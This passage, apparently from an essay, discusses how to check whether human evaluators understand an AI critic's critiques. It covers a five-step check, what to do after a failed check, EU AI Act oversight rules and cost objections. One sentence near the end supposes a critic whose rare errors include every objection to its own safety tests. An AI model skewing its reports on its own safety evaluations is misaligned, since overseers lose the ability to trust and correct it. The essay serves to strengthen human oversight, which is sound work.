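| Who answers | One candidate | A team, together | One evaluator |
| What the questions cover | Knowledge and skills for the job | The team's own work | A claimed flaw in somebody else's work |
| When | Before the person starts the job | After the team has accepted the work | Before the evaluator's final verdict |
| What a failure means | No licence | A pause in the work and in dependent releases | The final verdict doesn't count as the evaluator's own |

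### A check on one critique

The earlier sections suggest a five-step sequence for checking whether an evaluator understood a critique. Each step has some support from other fields, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. The evaluator studies the work without the critique and records a verdict.
2. They read the critique and mark where in the work the flaw is supposed to be.
3. The critique disappears from the screen, while the work stays.
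4. They answer a question about one look-alike case and make one prediction, with a short reason for each.
5. They give a final verdict.

The evaluator gives a first verdict before reading the critique because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The first verdict also shows whether the evaluator changed sides after reading the critique. An evaluator who changes sides and then fails the understanding check was probably deferring to the critique.

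For the classifier, the look-alike could be the system that picks its best run on a separate validation set, and the prediction could be what the average gap would be with the best of 5 runs instead of 20. Alice would probably get both wrong.

Two questions can be a useful check if both answers must be right. Under the previous section's assumptions, 81% of those who understand would pass (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 6% of those who don't (0.1 × 0.6), so someone who passes would have a 90% chance of having understood. However, about one in five people who understood would fail. These percentages rest on assumptions, so an organisation would have to measure its own.

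Someone also has to write the questions. Many flaws recur, so an organisation could prepare questions for each common type, such as picking the best run, tuning only one method or leaking test data into training. An expert would need to write new questions for an unfamiliar flaw. The critic could draft them, but a person would have to work out the answers independently.

### What to do after a failed check

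The organisation can explain the critique again, drop the final verdict or pass the decision to somebody else.

Asking an evaluator to explain a critique again makes sense when they will see many similar critiques. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a similar approach with 78 novice programmers. One group had to explain AI-written code in their own words before they could add it to their program. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and tried again. Later, everyone had 30 minutes to work on a program without AI. Of those who had been required to explain the code, 39% failed, compared with 77% of those who had used AI freely.

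This is good evidence that a check with feedback can teach people something. But the participants were beginners working on their own programs, and an AI did the grading, so the result may not carry over to evaluators reading critiques. After a second explanation, evaluators should also get new questions.

If an evaluator fails an understanding check and the organisation drops their final verdict, it can keep their first one, which they reached without the critic. If the verdicts are used to train an AI system, dropping some of them skews the training data. Evaluators will fail more often on difficult critiques, so the remaining verdicts will mostly concern easy flaws, and the system will learn little about difficult ones.

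Important decisions should go to another evaluator, who shouldn't see the first person's verdict. If nobody available passes the understanding check, the organisation has to decide without understanding the critique, and it should at least say so. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes recording this in a register, where decision-makers list what they did not fully understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must resolve the gap, have good grounds for relying on somebody else, or not decide.

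### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most evaluators of AI research fall outside it, but it is the best-known attempt to write understanding into law. Providers must design these systems and supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things:

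- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or overrule it;
- intervene or stop the system.

For certain systems that identify people, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

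The article requires only that overseers be *able* to understand the system, not that they show they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. This is easy, but an overseer who learned nothing from the training would still pass. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how many of the system's errors they catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes experts and time, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it isn't clear how often to repeat the test when the system or the staff change.

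There is also no agreed standard for how much understanding is enough. Without one, Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Asking evaluators questions about new cases would take more effort than a checklist and less than a full study. Their answers could at least be marked right or wrong, but this wouldn't determine what score should count as a pass.

### Objections

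The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues describe would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. That seems affordable for a leading AI company but not for most others. The auditors would also need expertise that few people have, and those who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it.

Checking a single critique takes less time, but far more of these checks are needed. The scientists who rated AI reviews of research papers spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. A three-minute check on every critique would add about a third to that, so evaluators would get through a quarter fewer in the same time. Developers already say that review can't keep up, and flaws in unreviewed work do harm too. Mitchell and colleagues note that people stop paying attention to constant requests for approval, and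 constant checks could have the same effect.

The best way to limit the time spent on checks is to test evaluators on a random sample of critiques. Checking one critique in five adds only about 6% to the time, and evaluators who don't know which critiques will be checked have a reason to read them all carefully. By the same formula used for audits, if someone fails to understand a quarter of the critiques they read, nine random checks have a 90% chance of catching it at least once, assuming the check makes no mistakes. Slower review also isn't always worse. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who had to explain the code accomplished about as much with AI as those who didn't.

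An experienced evaluator may correctly sense that a result is wrong without being able to explain why, and a check that demands reasons would throw away that verdict. This is a strong objection to audits, which rely on spoken answers, but a weaker one to look-alikes and predictions, which people can answer without stating a principle. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero solved new positions even though nobody had told them what the positions had in common.

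An organisation could score evaluators' answers to the checks first and use their reasons only in doubtful cases. It could also keep evaluators who do badly on the checks but are good at catching planted flaws. If their intuition is real, they should be able to tell a flawed case from a similar one without the flaw. If they can't, they were probably reacting to familiar words.

The most serious objection to understanding checks is that an evaluator who partly understands critiques can do worse than one who always defers to the critic. If 95% of the critiques are correct, an evaluator who always defers is right 95% of the time. An evaluator who understands enough to reject 60% of the false critiques, but also rejects 10% of the correct ones, is right only 88.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6).

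To do better than always deferring to the critic, the second evaluator would have to reject fewer than about 3% of the correct critiques. If the critic were right only 75% of the time, they could reject up to 20% and still do better than deferring. So the better the critic, the more an evaluator has to understand before their own judgement improves the result. By this argument, organisations should measure how reliable the critic is on each kind of work and tell people when to defer.

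For many routine decisions this is right. But somebody has to measure the critic's reliability, which means telling correct critiques from false ones without relying on the critic. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, separates tasks with an easy, bounded check from tasks without one. Where such a check exists, as when a critic points out a wrong digit in a sum, people need little skill to verify the answer, so an organisation can easily find out how far to trust the critic. For unfamiliar, research-level problems, where AI is most useful, no such check exists, and verifying an answer takes nearly as much competence as producing it.

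Past accuracy is also a poor guide if the critic is given new kinds of work, or if its rare mistakes occur where they do the most damage. An average accuracy of 95% would not be very reassuring if the false 5% included every objection to the critic's own safety tests.

Evaluators who pass an understanding check could overrule the critic, while those who fail could defer to it or hand the decision to someone else. The organisation would record each verdict as a judgement or a deferral, and count only the judgements as evidence about the critic. If Alice and Bob both accept the critique of the classifier but only one of them passed the check, the record would show one independent opinion instead of two.
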